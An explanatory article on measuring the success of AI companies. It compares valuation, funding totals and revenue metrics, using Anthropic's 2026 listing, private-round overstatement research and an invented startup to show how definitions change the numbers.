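# How to judge the success of AI companies: valuation, funding and the alternatives

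## What "success" can mean for an AI company

An AI company builds artificial intelligence models, sells products that run on them, or supplies the materials for making them. A few, known as frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Mistral in France and several Chinese developers compete with them. News reports usually rank AI companies by two figures: valuation, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and total funding, which is the money investors have put in. Both figures describe what investors did, so they may be of little use to someone choosing an employer or a supplier, or deciding which AI law to support.

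### From funding round to public listing

A startup's founders begin by owning all its shares. To pay for work that customers do not yet fund, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price, in what is called a funding round. The earliest is usually the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. The buyers are mostly venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in many young companies and expect a few large gains to cover many losses. Every round leaves the existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company, which they accept if they think the new money will make the whole company worth more.

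Employees often receive part of their pay as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed exercise price. An option pays off only if the shares end up worth more than that price.

While a company stays private, its shareholders cannot easily sell their shares. They can wait for another company to buy the business, look for a private buyer for their shares, or hope for an initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can trade the shares on an exchange. In the United States, a company that wants to list files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first submitted a confidential draft and said this gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review.

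Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, shows who receives the money in a listing. Of the 825 million shares then on offer, the company was selling about 801 million and existing holders about 24 million, from which Anthropic gets nothing. Anthropic raised both the number of shares and the price before trading began two days after this filing. The cover also carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus, so a listing does not mean that a regulator has endorsed the company's quality.

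### Why frontier developers need so much capital

A conventional software company can start small, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. A frontier developer has to pay for computing power ("compute") to train a model before it has anything to sell, and pays again whenever a customer uses the model. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

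Developers also have to reserve this capacity before they know how much they will sell. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven infrastructure contracts in the prospectus to get $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that sum, so it must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, and Tully notes that Anthropic has begun in some cases to buy the chips itself instead of having a partner pay for them.

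Some laboratories need compute years before they have customers. Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start, had no product in July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake. Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it multiply its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

The other large need is staff. Few people have trained a leading model, and investors compete to back them. In *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, Rojas (2026) argues that venture firms now put a price on particular researchers and on the chance that those researchers will find a cheaper way to build AI.

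Inputs are what a company spends or uses, such as money, chips and staff. An output is what it produces with them, such as a trained model, a research paper or a product on sale. An outcome is a change in the world that follows, such as a hospital finding more cancers or a clerk losing a job. Money raised is an input that the company may not have used yet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts the amount Anthropic had raised at $141 billion and the amount it still had on hand at $131 billion.

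A company can also produce results before it earns revenue from them. Vardhan (2026), in *Too Early for Revenue?*, gives the example of a rocket startup whose engine restarts successfully in a test. The company is closer to a working business, but its income statement looks the same as before. Vardhan also warns that a founder can keep pointing to the future without explaining what the latest spending has established.

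### Four kinds of success

Financial return is what owners gain on what they paid. It depends on the price each investor paid, so one company can reward some of its backers and disappoint others. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes report, describes a two-part funding round at Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former Google DeepMind scientist David Silver. Investors first put in $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million before the new cash. Roughly a month later, the company raised another $1.1 billion at $4 billion before the new cash, and headlines reported a valuation of $5.1 billion. If someone then bought the company for half the headline figure, the first investment would still be worth many times its original amount, while the later one would have lost about half its value, leaving aside any protection in the investors' contracts.

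Commercial performance means whether customers pay, whether they come back, and whether they pay more than it costs to serve them. A company can do well on this measure with hardly any outside investment. It can also do well while its latest shareholders lose money because they paid too much for their shares.

A company achieves its mission when the world has changed in the way the company set out to change it. The mission may be narrow, such as training models on less data, or very broad. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. In its registration statement, Anthropic gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and sales figures cannot show whether it has achieved this.

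Safety concerns the harm that a company's systems cause or could cause, and the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards. Much of the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call this an externality, and it does not appear in the accounts of either the seller or the buyer. A company with no recorded incidents may have good safeguards, may have been lucky, or may not have released anything.

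These four can support one another. Revenue pays for safety research, and a developer with a reputation for safety may win cautious customers. But they can also conflict. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Mowshowitz thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors, and so played down both the danger and the costs it would bear for safety. Both are commentators' judgments, and neither measured the effect.

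### The measure depends on the decision

An investor deciding whether to buy at today's price cares about future return, but even investors disagree about what counts as evidence of it. In an essay summarised by Vardhan, Martin Casado of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz distinguishes four grounds for investing: financial performance, a technology's power to create markets, exceptional founders, and speculation about prices. He worries that investors mix these justifications without a consistent philosophy. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, for example, justifies an investment in an AI laboratory by citing the founders' character and talent, and their belief that models could learn from far less data. The laboratory did not yet have revenue to support either reason.

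A job applicant may take the same valuation as a promise about pay. Huxiu reports that at companies that raise money in two parts, as Ineffable Intelligence did, people who join after the announcement get stock options with an exercise price closer to the headline valuation than to the average that investors paid. They take more risk for a smaller possible gain. An applicant would do better to ask for the exercise price and the average investors paid, and to consider separately whether the work is worth doing.

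A business customer has to decide whether to depend on a supplier. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the research firm Forrester, contrasts the financial progress that investors will demand with what matters to business buyers, such as costs and trust. These can conflict, since a price rise that pleases shareholders raises the customer's costs. Funding still matters to buyers because a supplier that runs out of money can't keep serving them.

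A regulator deciding what to permit, inspect or forbid needs to know about harm to everyone, including people who aren't shareholders or customers. Revenue and user numbers are useful to it only for estimating how many people a failure could reach. A donor who cares about AI safety wants to know what an extra gift would change compared with what would happen anyway (the counterfactual). A large funding round counts against a company here, because the company can probably pay for the work itself.

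Citizens have the broadest range of interests in AI companies and usually the least information about them. They may have to judge specific proposals. Axios mentions one by Senator Bernie Sanders for a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies, and one by Senator Elizabeth Warren for a tax on data centres. A citizen weighing the Sanders fund would have reason to care about valuation as well as jobs, power bills and the risk of disaster.

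### The parts of a measure

Any measure of success has a thing of interest, which is what the person asking cares about, and usually a proxy, a countable stand-in for it. The proxy is based on data that somebody collected over some period by some rule. Often there is also a target, the level that counts as good enough.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its product is useful. As a proxy for usefulness, it might choose run-rate revenue, which is a recent short period's revenue scaled up to a year. The data would be last month's sales multiplied by twelve, and the target might be $100 million. The proxy, the data and the target can each fail. Customers may pay for a product and later regret it, last month may have been unusual, and a sales team that has to reach $100 million may offer discounts that make the business worse.

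### Five tests and two companies

Five questions help to show how much weight a measure can bear:

1. Does it track the thing of interest?
2. Would two assessors, working separately, reach the same result?
3. Can it compare one company with another?
4. Can the result be credited to the company, rather than to events around it?
5. How easily can the company improve the figure without improving the thing of interest?

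Two young companies show why the questions matter. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that began in late 2025, works on training AI with less data and computing power and has no product on sale. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Rojas adds that it has no revenue and about two dozen staff. OOAK, based in Paris and San Francisco, licenses companies' internal records, such as emails, documents and code. It removes identifying details and turns the records into practice environments for AI agents, which it sells to frontier developers. *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* (Butcher, 2026) reports the company's claim that it has passed a $100 million revenue run rate on $3.7 million of seed money and makes a profit on each deal.

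Ranked by money raised, Flapping Airplanes is more than 300 times ahead. On revenue it has nothing to set against OOAK's sales.

The $6 billion figure reflects what some investors expect of the laboratory. A model that matched a rival's after training on much less data would be evidence that the research works. OOAK's revenue is a more direct measure of usefulness, since its customers are expert buyers spending real money. It is weaker evidence that they are satisfied, because Butcher gives no renewal figures or customer opinions. Revenue also can't show whether the anonymisation protects the employees whose messages OOAK has licensed.

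Assessors can disagree even when they work from the same document. From Anthropic's prospectus, Tully put the company's infrastructure contracts at $630 billion, while Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. They probably counted different things as commitments, so anyone measuring them carefully would first define the term.

The clearest problem with comparing AI companies is that some lack the figure being compared. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no share price of its own, so a ranking by valuation must either leave it out or use Alphabet's valuation, which also includes a search engine. Research laboratories are hard to compare even with each other. Rojas notes that Thinking Machines Lab, which investors often group with Flapping Airplanes, reportedly has a run rate above $100 million.

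It is unclear how much credit either company deserves for its financial results. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled between January and October 2026, when investors were paying high prices for many laboratories without products, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise reflects the company's own progress. OOAK sells to developers that are spending investors' money, so its sales could fall if that money ran out, even if the quality of its data stayed the same.

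A company can game its run rate by basing it on its best month, and OOAK sells mostly one-off extracts of data, so a strong month may not repeat. A two-part funding round can likewise raise a headline valuation. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, told Forbes that founders use the high figure to mislead employees and later investors, and he blamed the venture firm Sequoia in particular. Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire called that unfair, according to Huxiu, saying that later investors offered the high price freely and that it was far above what the early ones would have paid. Both can be right, since the later investors did value the company at $4 billion before their money went in, but a reader who saw only the headline would not have known that others had just bought in at a valuation of about $55 million.

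## What valuation and money raised measure

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A post-money valuation includes the cash just invested, so the pre-money valuation was $900 billion. The investors' stake from this round is the amount they paid divided by the post-money valuation, which is 65/965, or 6.7%. Dividing by the pre-money valuation is a common mistake and would give 7.2%.

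Investors paid $65 billion for about a fifteenth of the company, and the $965 billion valuation assumes that every other share was worth the same. Three months earlier the valuation was $380 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Part of the increase was the new cash, so it is fairer to compare $380 billion with $900 billion, which excludes that cash.

### One share price, two valuations

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that 980 million shares were offered for about $81 billion in all. According to the story, the shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17% on the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close.

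At $97.17 a share, a valuation of $1.75 trillion implies about 18.0 billion shares, so the 980 million on offer were 5.4% of the total.

Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported a much lower figure for the same closing price. At $97.17 a share, $1.3 trillion corresponds to about 13.4 billion shares. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the two figures use different share counts. The smaller count covers shares that already exist, or "shares outstanding", which Anthropic expected to number about 13.09 billion before it enlarged the offer. The larger, "fully diluted" count adds options, stock promised to employees and other securities that could become shares later.

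The choice of count greatly affects the valuation. Anthropic published its first price range on 10 November, and headlines that day gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced all of them to the same filing. The table below applies both counts to the prices that followed.

| Moment | Share price | Value on 13.4 billion shares outstanding | Value on 18.0 billion fully diluted shares |
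|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | $1.01 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.10 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $1.61 trillion | $2.17 trillion |

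Switching from one share count to the other changes the valuation as much as the 34% jump at the first trade did. Both counts are valid, but the smaller leaves out claims that employees already hold, while the larger treats an option as a whole share even though its holder must still pay to exercise it.

Private companies normally report post-money valuations on the fully diluted share count, so comparing a listing with an earlier round requires the same count. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose 55% between May and the offer, from $965 billion to $1.49 trillion. Comparing the May figure with $1.11 trillion, which is not fully diluted, would show a rise of only 15%.

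Even the 55% overstates what a shareholder gained, because the company had issued more shares in the meantime. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) used a count of about 16.94 billion fully diluted shares, which works out to about $59 a share. A rise from $59 to $83 is a gain of 41%.

### How a few trades price the whole company

Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives the prices for 24 November. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that the shares had dropped below the offer price before the exchange opened that morning. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $800 billion in the ten days after its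 low, and the company's prospects are unlikely to have changed by that much.

Swings of this size are possible because the latest trade sets the price of every share, including the great majority that nobody is selling. Each extra dollar on the share price adds $18 billion to the valuation, even if only a few thousand shares change hands at that price. If all the holders tried to sell at once, they would get far less than the last price. A buyer who wanted the whole company might have to pay more, because holders who are content to keep their shares would want a better offer.

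The problem is worse before a company goes public. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported that private sales of existing shares in July implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI, but that almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares. A price based on so few sales mostly reflects how much a few buyers wanted the shares.

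Public buyers also didn't get control of Anthropic. They paid $83 for a share of its future profits, with very little say in how it earns them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to any profit. A company owned by the co-founders holds that share, and a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

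### Why private valuations run high

Most private companies have more than one class of shares. Founders and employees hold common shares, while venture investors usually receive convertible preferred shares. When the company is sold, these investors can either take back what they paid before the common shareholders get anything, or convert to common shares and take their fraction of the sale price. If an investor with first claim on the proceeds invests *I* at a post-money valuation of *P*, and the company sells for *X*, the investor receives the larger of *X* × *I*/*P* and *I* (or all of *X*, if *X* is less than *I*).

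Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 100 million new preferred shares, at $1 each, in a company that then has a billion shares in total. The post-money valuation is $1 billion. The company has an even chance of selling for $1.5 billion or for $50 million. In the good case, the investor converts to common shares and collects 10%, or $150 million. In the bad case, the investor takes the whole $50 million and the common shareholders get nothing. The investor's average payout is $100 million, so the price was fair, ignoring interest. But the average value of the company is $775 million, so the post-money valuation overstates it by 29%, and a common share is worth 75 cents.

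In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) applied a fuller version of this calculation to 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Lawyers and law students read each company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out what each class of share receives. Gornall and Strebulaev then modelled each company's future value as a random path with an annual volatility of 90%, ending in a sale, a listing or a failure after four years on average. They calculated the current value at which the newest investors' expected payout, discounted for time, equalled what those investors had paid. In their simplest case, a round at $1 billion post-money implied a company value of $771 million.

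Every company in the sample had a fair value below its reported valuation. The average overstatement was 50% and the median was 37%. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) revised the average to 48% and found 14 companies whose reported valuations were more than double their fair value. Common shares were overstated more, by an average of 56% in the revised version, and 65 of the 135 companies were no longer unicorns at fair value.

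The size of the overstatement depends on the contract. In the simplest case it was 30%, and a promise to return twice the investment in a sale raised it to 94%. Uber had given its latest investors few special rights, and its valuation was only 12% too high. The payments company Square had promised its 2014 investors at least a 20% gain if it went public. They paid $15.46 a share, which gave Square a headline valuation of $6 billion, but the company was worth $2.2 billion according to the model. A year later Square went public at $9 a share and had to give those investors an extra $93 million of stock.

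Employees are the most likely to be misled. At the time, Square was issuing options with an exercise price of $9.11. An employee who subtracted that from $15.46 would have valued each option at $6.35, but the model gives $2.85.

A valuation can rise while a company gets into trouble. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, during a financial crisis and after several failed launch attempts, by promising the new investors twice their money back in a sale. Its post-money valuation rose 36%, while Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since a company that needs money in a bad year may have no other terms to offer.

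These estimates depend on assumptions about how companies exit. The median overstatement drops from 37% to 23% if companies always choose between a sale and a listing to suit the common shareholders, and rises to 48% if every exit above $1 billion is a listing. The model also assumes the newest investors paid a fair price, so it can't show whether they overpaid.

Anthropic's listing largely removed this problem. Its two main share classes, one for the public and one mostly for business partners, differ in voting and conversion rights but have the same claim on profits, so one price can be used to value both. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Until it does, comparing the two companies fairly would require knowing the terms of OpenAI's latest shares as well as their price.

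### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the companies that fund AI developers expect to recover money by selling to them. Anthropic's May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also took part. The announcement of the round also listed new agreements for computing capacity with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom. At the November listing, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

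Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, so money it invests can return as revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's quarterly report lists $8.0 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade (Fortune, June 2026). Amazon also books a gain whenever a new funding round raises the value of its stake, and its gains on Anthropic came to $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026. Parameter reports a similar arrangement at Google, which has pledged to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic is to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services over five years.

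Anthropic's own accounts showed a paper loss of about $80 billion as its share price rose. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that grew more valuable along with the shares.

A supplier may pay more for a customer's shares than other investors would. Suppose a chipmaker buys $5 billion of a laboratory's shares, and the laboratory spends the $5 billion on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. If the laboratory would not have bought those chips otherwise, the net cost of the shares to the chipmaker is $2.5 billion, so it can accept a valuation that an investor with nothing to sell would refuse. If the laboratory would have bought the chips anyway, the investment adds no sales, and the chipmaker has no reason to overpay.

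The effect on Anthropic's price was probably small. Investment firms led the May round, and the cloud companies supplied less than a quarter of it. In November the suppliers paid the same $83 as the public and contributed about a fifth of the total. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence is harder to interpret, because that lab had no customers whose spending could support the price, and it planned to spend the money on more compute.

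Suppliers' money can't cover Anthropic's bills for long, either. Singh puts the company's computing and infrastructure commitments at about $900.9 billion, more than seven times what the listing raised, so customers or later investors will have to pay most of it. If demand for AI fell, Amazon could sell less to Anthropic and also have to write down its stake in the company.

Investors can also be customers. Amazon and Google sell Claude to their cloud clients. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, warned in June that Anthropic's record of keeping and expanding its customers' spending might look weaker without those two.

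### Money raised is an input

Total funding also depends on what one counts, though it seems more solid than valuation because somebody paid it. Most headlines about Anthropic's listing gave $81 billion. The banks running the sale then used their right to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Adding the suppliers' separate purchase makes $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold shares, so Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees.

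Adding up announcements can also count the same money twice. The $15 billion from cloud companies in Anthropic's May round was money they had promised earlier, so anyone who had already counted those promises would have to subtract it.

Money raised buys time, staff and compute, but it does not show what a company has done with them. A low total may even be a good sign. OOAK built up its sales after a very small seed round, which suggests that revenue from customers funded its growth.

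Raising money also gives investors a claim on future profit. For the May investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, their $65 billion has to grow to about $169 billion, and Anthropic has to be worth about $2.5 trillion. That assumes it pays no dividends and issues no more shares, and it has already issued more than a billion. A laboratory that raises $1 billion before it has a product takes on a smaller obligation of the same kind.

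### How well valuations predict what happens next

By August 2017, 44 of the companies in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample had listed, been sold or closed. The researchers compared each company's final value with its last private valuation, set on average 18 months earlier, and sorted the companies into fifths by that ratio. The last valuation was a good forecast for the middle fifth, which ended at 97% of it on average. The bottom fifth averaged 1% and the top fifth 213%.

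The special terms in the contracts had some predictive value. In the bottom fifth, the last valuation had overstated fair value by 79% on average, compared with 43% in the top fifth. This is consistent with struggling companies offering investors generous terms to keep their headline valuation up. But each fifth holds only about nine companies, and 91 of the 135 were still private, so the results may change as more of them go public, are sold or fail.

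Whether raising more money leads to success is harder to establish. Investors give the most to companies that already look promising, so those companies would probably do better than average even if the money made no difference. A company with several years of cash can also survive without customers. A study that found well-funded companies survive longer would therefore show little about the quality of their work. A better test would compare companies that looked equally promising but happened to raise different amounts.

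Large funding rounds and overstated valuations have preceded both poor and good outcomes. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft, one of its investors, hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and what remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Better Place, an electric-car company in the unicorn sample, went bankrupt 18 months after a round that had overstated its value by 120%. By the same model, SpaceX's 2008 valuation was about four times its fair value, a larger overstatement than Better Place's. SpaceX ended its first day as a public company in June 2026 at $2.1 trillion.

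### What a valuation does tell

People who buy shares are paying for profits they expect later. In the textbook method, an analyst forecasts the cash a company will produce for its owners each year, discounts each amount for delay and risk, and adds them up. Many buyers never do this calculation, but when shares trade freely, investors who do can bet against those who don't. Buyers lose money if they are wrong, and the lead investors in a private round usually see accounts that outsiders cannot. A valuation is therefore better evidence about future profit than most commentators' opinions.

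A valuation may still be weak evidence. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues that nobody can forecast the inputs for a company whose industry may be unrecognisable in five years. He jokes that whether an analyst gets $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether they assume perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. That exaggerates a little, since at a discount rate of 8% the extra half point raises the value of a steadily growing stream of cash by about 11%. Growth over the next few years affects the valuation much more.

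Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated what an investor would earn over ten years after buying Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation. If revenue reached about $82 billion in the next year and then grew at the pace of Alphabet's best decade, the investor would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If revenue reached $193 billion instead, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic's short history is consistent with either revenue figure.

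A valuation is also an average over good and bad futures, so a high one does not mean that a company will probably succeed. Ignoring the time investors would have to wait, Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion valuation would be reasonable if the company had a one-in-ten chance of being worth $60 billion and a nine-in-ten chance of being worth nothing. A venture fund can make money by placing many bets like that, but an employee can't spread the risk in the same way because they have only one job at a time.

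Prices also move for reasons outside the company. Stan reports that on the day Anthropic listed, worries about AI pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows. An investor who grows more nervous, or who can earn more on government bonds, will pay less for the same forecast of profit. So when an AI company's valuation falls, it helps to check first whether its competitors' valuations fell by as much.

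## Revenue, margins and cash

Sales and cost figures show what customers pay a company now and what it spends to serve them. They depend less on investors' mood than a share price does. But most have several accepted definitions, so a company can pick the one that suits it.

An invented startup, Fennel, shows how much the choice matters. Fennel sells an AI system that checks freight invoices for errors. Its revenue last December was $3 million: $1 million from subscriptions, $1.6 million from per-invoice fees, and $400,000 from one-off work to connect new customers. Two shipping companies had also signed two-year contracts, starting in April and worth a combined $9 million a year. Revenue the previous December was $800,000, including about $333,000 from subscriptions. Over the year in between, Fennel had $20 million in revenue and spent $30 million more cash than it took in.

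### Six measures of one startup

Run-rate revenue is the latest month's revenue times twelve, so Fennel's is $36 million. That is well above the $20 million it earned during the year, because sales were growing. Without the one-off connection work, the run rate is $31.2 million.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is meant to count only sales that will repeat, which for Fennel means the $12 million from subscriptions. But no accounting standard defines ARR, so Fennel could also count $19.2 million in invoice fees and $9 million from the contracts that start in April, and announce $40.2 million.

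Remaining performance obligations are the amounts customers have committed to pay for service they have yet to receive. Fennel has $6 million from subscriptions, which have six months left on average, and $18 million from shipping contracts. If the shipping companies can cancel without penalty, only the $6 million counts. The invoice fees add nothing, although they brought in more than half of December's revenue.

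Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. In December Fennel spent $1.5 million on computing and $300,000 on customer support, which left 40% of its revenue. If $600,000 of the computing went on free trials and Fennel classed that as marketing, its gross margin would rise to 60%, though its total spending would be the same.

Net revenue retention is the amount a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. Fennel had 50 customers, who paid $800,000 in the earlier December. Twenty have left, and the other 30 now pay $1.2 million, so retention is 150%. But one haulage company raised its spending from $100,000 to $600,000, and without that customer retention is 86%.

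The burn multiple is net cash burned divided by new recurring revenue. Investors often regard a multiple below about 1.5 as good and one above 3 as poor. On subscriptions alone, Fennel's ARR rose by $8 million, so it burned $3.75 for each new dollar of ARR. On its broadest count, ARR rose by $30.6 million, so the multiple is 0.98.

| Measure | Calculation | Generous count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
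| Run-rate revenue | Latest month × 12 | $36 million | $31.2 million |
| Annual recurring revenue | Repeating monthly revenue × 12 | $40.2 million | $12 million |
| Contracted but undelivered revenue | Committed payments for future service | $24 million | $6 million |
| Gross margin | (Revenue − cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue | 60% | 40% |
| Net revenue retention | Last year's customers: revenue now ÷ revenue then | 150% | 86% |
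| Burn multiple | Net cash burned ÷ new recurring revenue | 0.98 | 3.75 |

### Why AI strains these measures

Investors developed most of these measures for subscription software, where a customer pays a fixed annual fee, serving one more user costs almost nothing, and changing supplier can take months. AI companies often have none of those advantages.

Many AI companies charge by use. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attribute about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 to business customers who pay for what they consume. Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted but undelivered revenue, less than it earned in the second quarter. The timing of that revenue is not fixed, because usage affects when Anthropic can record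 it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

Usage billing can also produce much higher retention figures than subscriptions do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. This is strong evidence that they found more uses for Claude, but usage billing lets customers cut their spending as freely as they increase it, without signing anything.

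Every sale also uses computing power. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) repeats the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. If Anthropic had sold half as much in the first half of 2026 with the same capacity, it would have spent about $1.10 on compute for each dollar of revenue instead of 55 cents.

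Anthropic's gross margin depends on how much of that compute counts as serving customers. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion, which implies a gross margin of about 85%. Subtracting all compute and infrastructure costs instead gives 45%. Most of the difference should be research and training, but the exact split is uncertain because they also put research computing at $9.7 billion, more than the $8.945 billion Anthropic reported for all compute. The lower margin is probably the better guide to the business. Much of a developer's training is in practice a running cost, because a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model.

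Customers can also switch quickly, since moving to a rival model may take only a small change to their software. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz blames that quarter's slower growth partly on Claude models that users disliked and on an impressive rival model from OpenAI. High retention in one year is therefore weaker evidence of retention in the next than it would be for a payroll system.

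### Recurring revenue from contracts that have not started

In October 2026, founders and investors argued over how AI startups present their growth. Critics asked whether startups clearly tell backers, employees and customers which business is active and which contracts have yet to produce any sales (Chang, 2026, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*).

Fennel's April contracts are an example of this. A signed contract is evidence of demand, arguably better evidence than a month of invoice fees that customers could stop paying at any time, and Fennel would have good reason to mention it. But the shipping companies may start late, use less than they planned, or cancel if the system does not work with their records. An investor who hears "$40.2 million of ARR" will assume that customers are already paying at that rate, when December's repeating revenue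 was $31.2 million a year, even including usage fees. Stating the $9 million separately, with its start date, would prevent this misunderstanding.

Reported ARR can also include revenue that doesn't recur. Most of OOAK's reported $100 million of ARR, for instance, comes from one-off sales. An outsider can test an ARR figure by asking how much the company billed last month and how much of that the same customers have to pay again.

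### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was almost $50 billion. Both figures are September sales scaled up to a full year.

The difference came mainly from sales through partners. Cloud companies such as Amazon resell AI models to their own clients and keep part of the price. Mills explains the two ways to count such a sale in a second article, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross counting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI uses net counting, recording only its own share as revenue. Accounting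 rules allow either method, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

The accounting method changes revenue but not profit. Suppose the cloud company keeps $16 of the $100 and computing costs $40. The developer has $44 left under either method, which is 44% of gross revenue ($100) or 52% of net revenue ($84). A company that reports net revenue therefore looks smaller and more profitable.

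OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, but an anonymous person gave its side in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL. This person said the higher number was mainly an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Mills's sources add that investors had wanted such a comparison. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that OpenAI also told investors its run rate had grown 77% in the third quarter.

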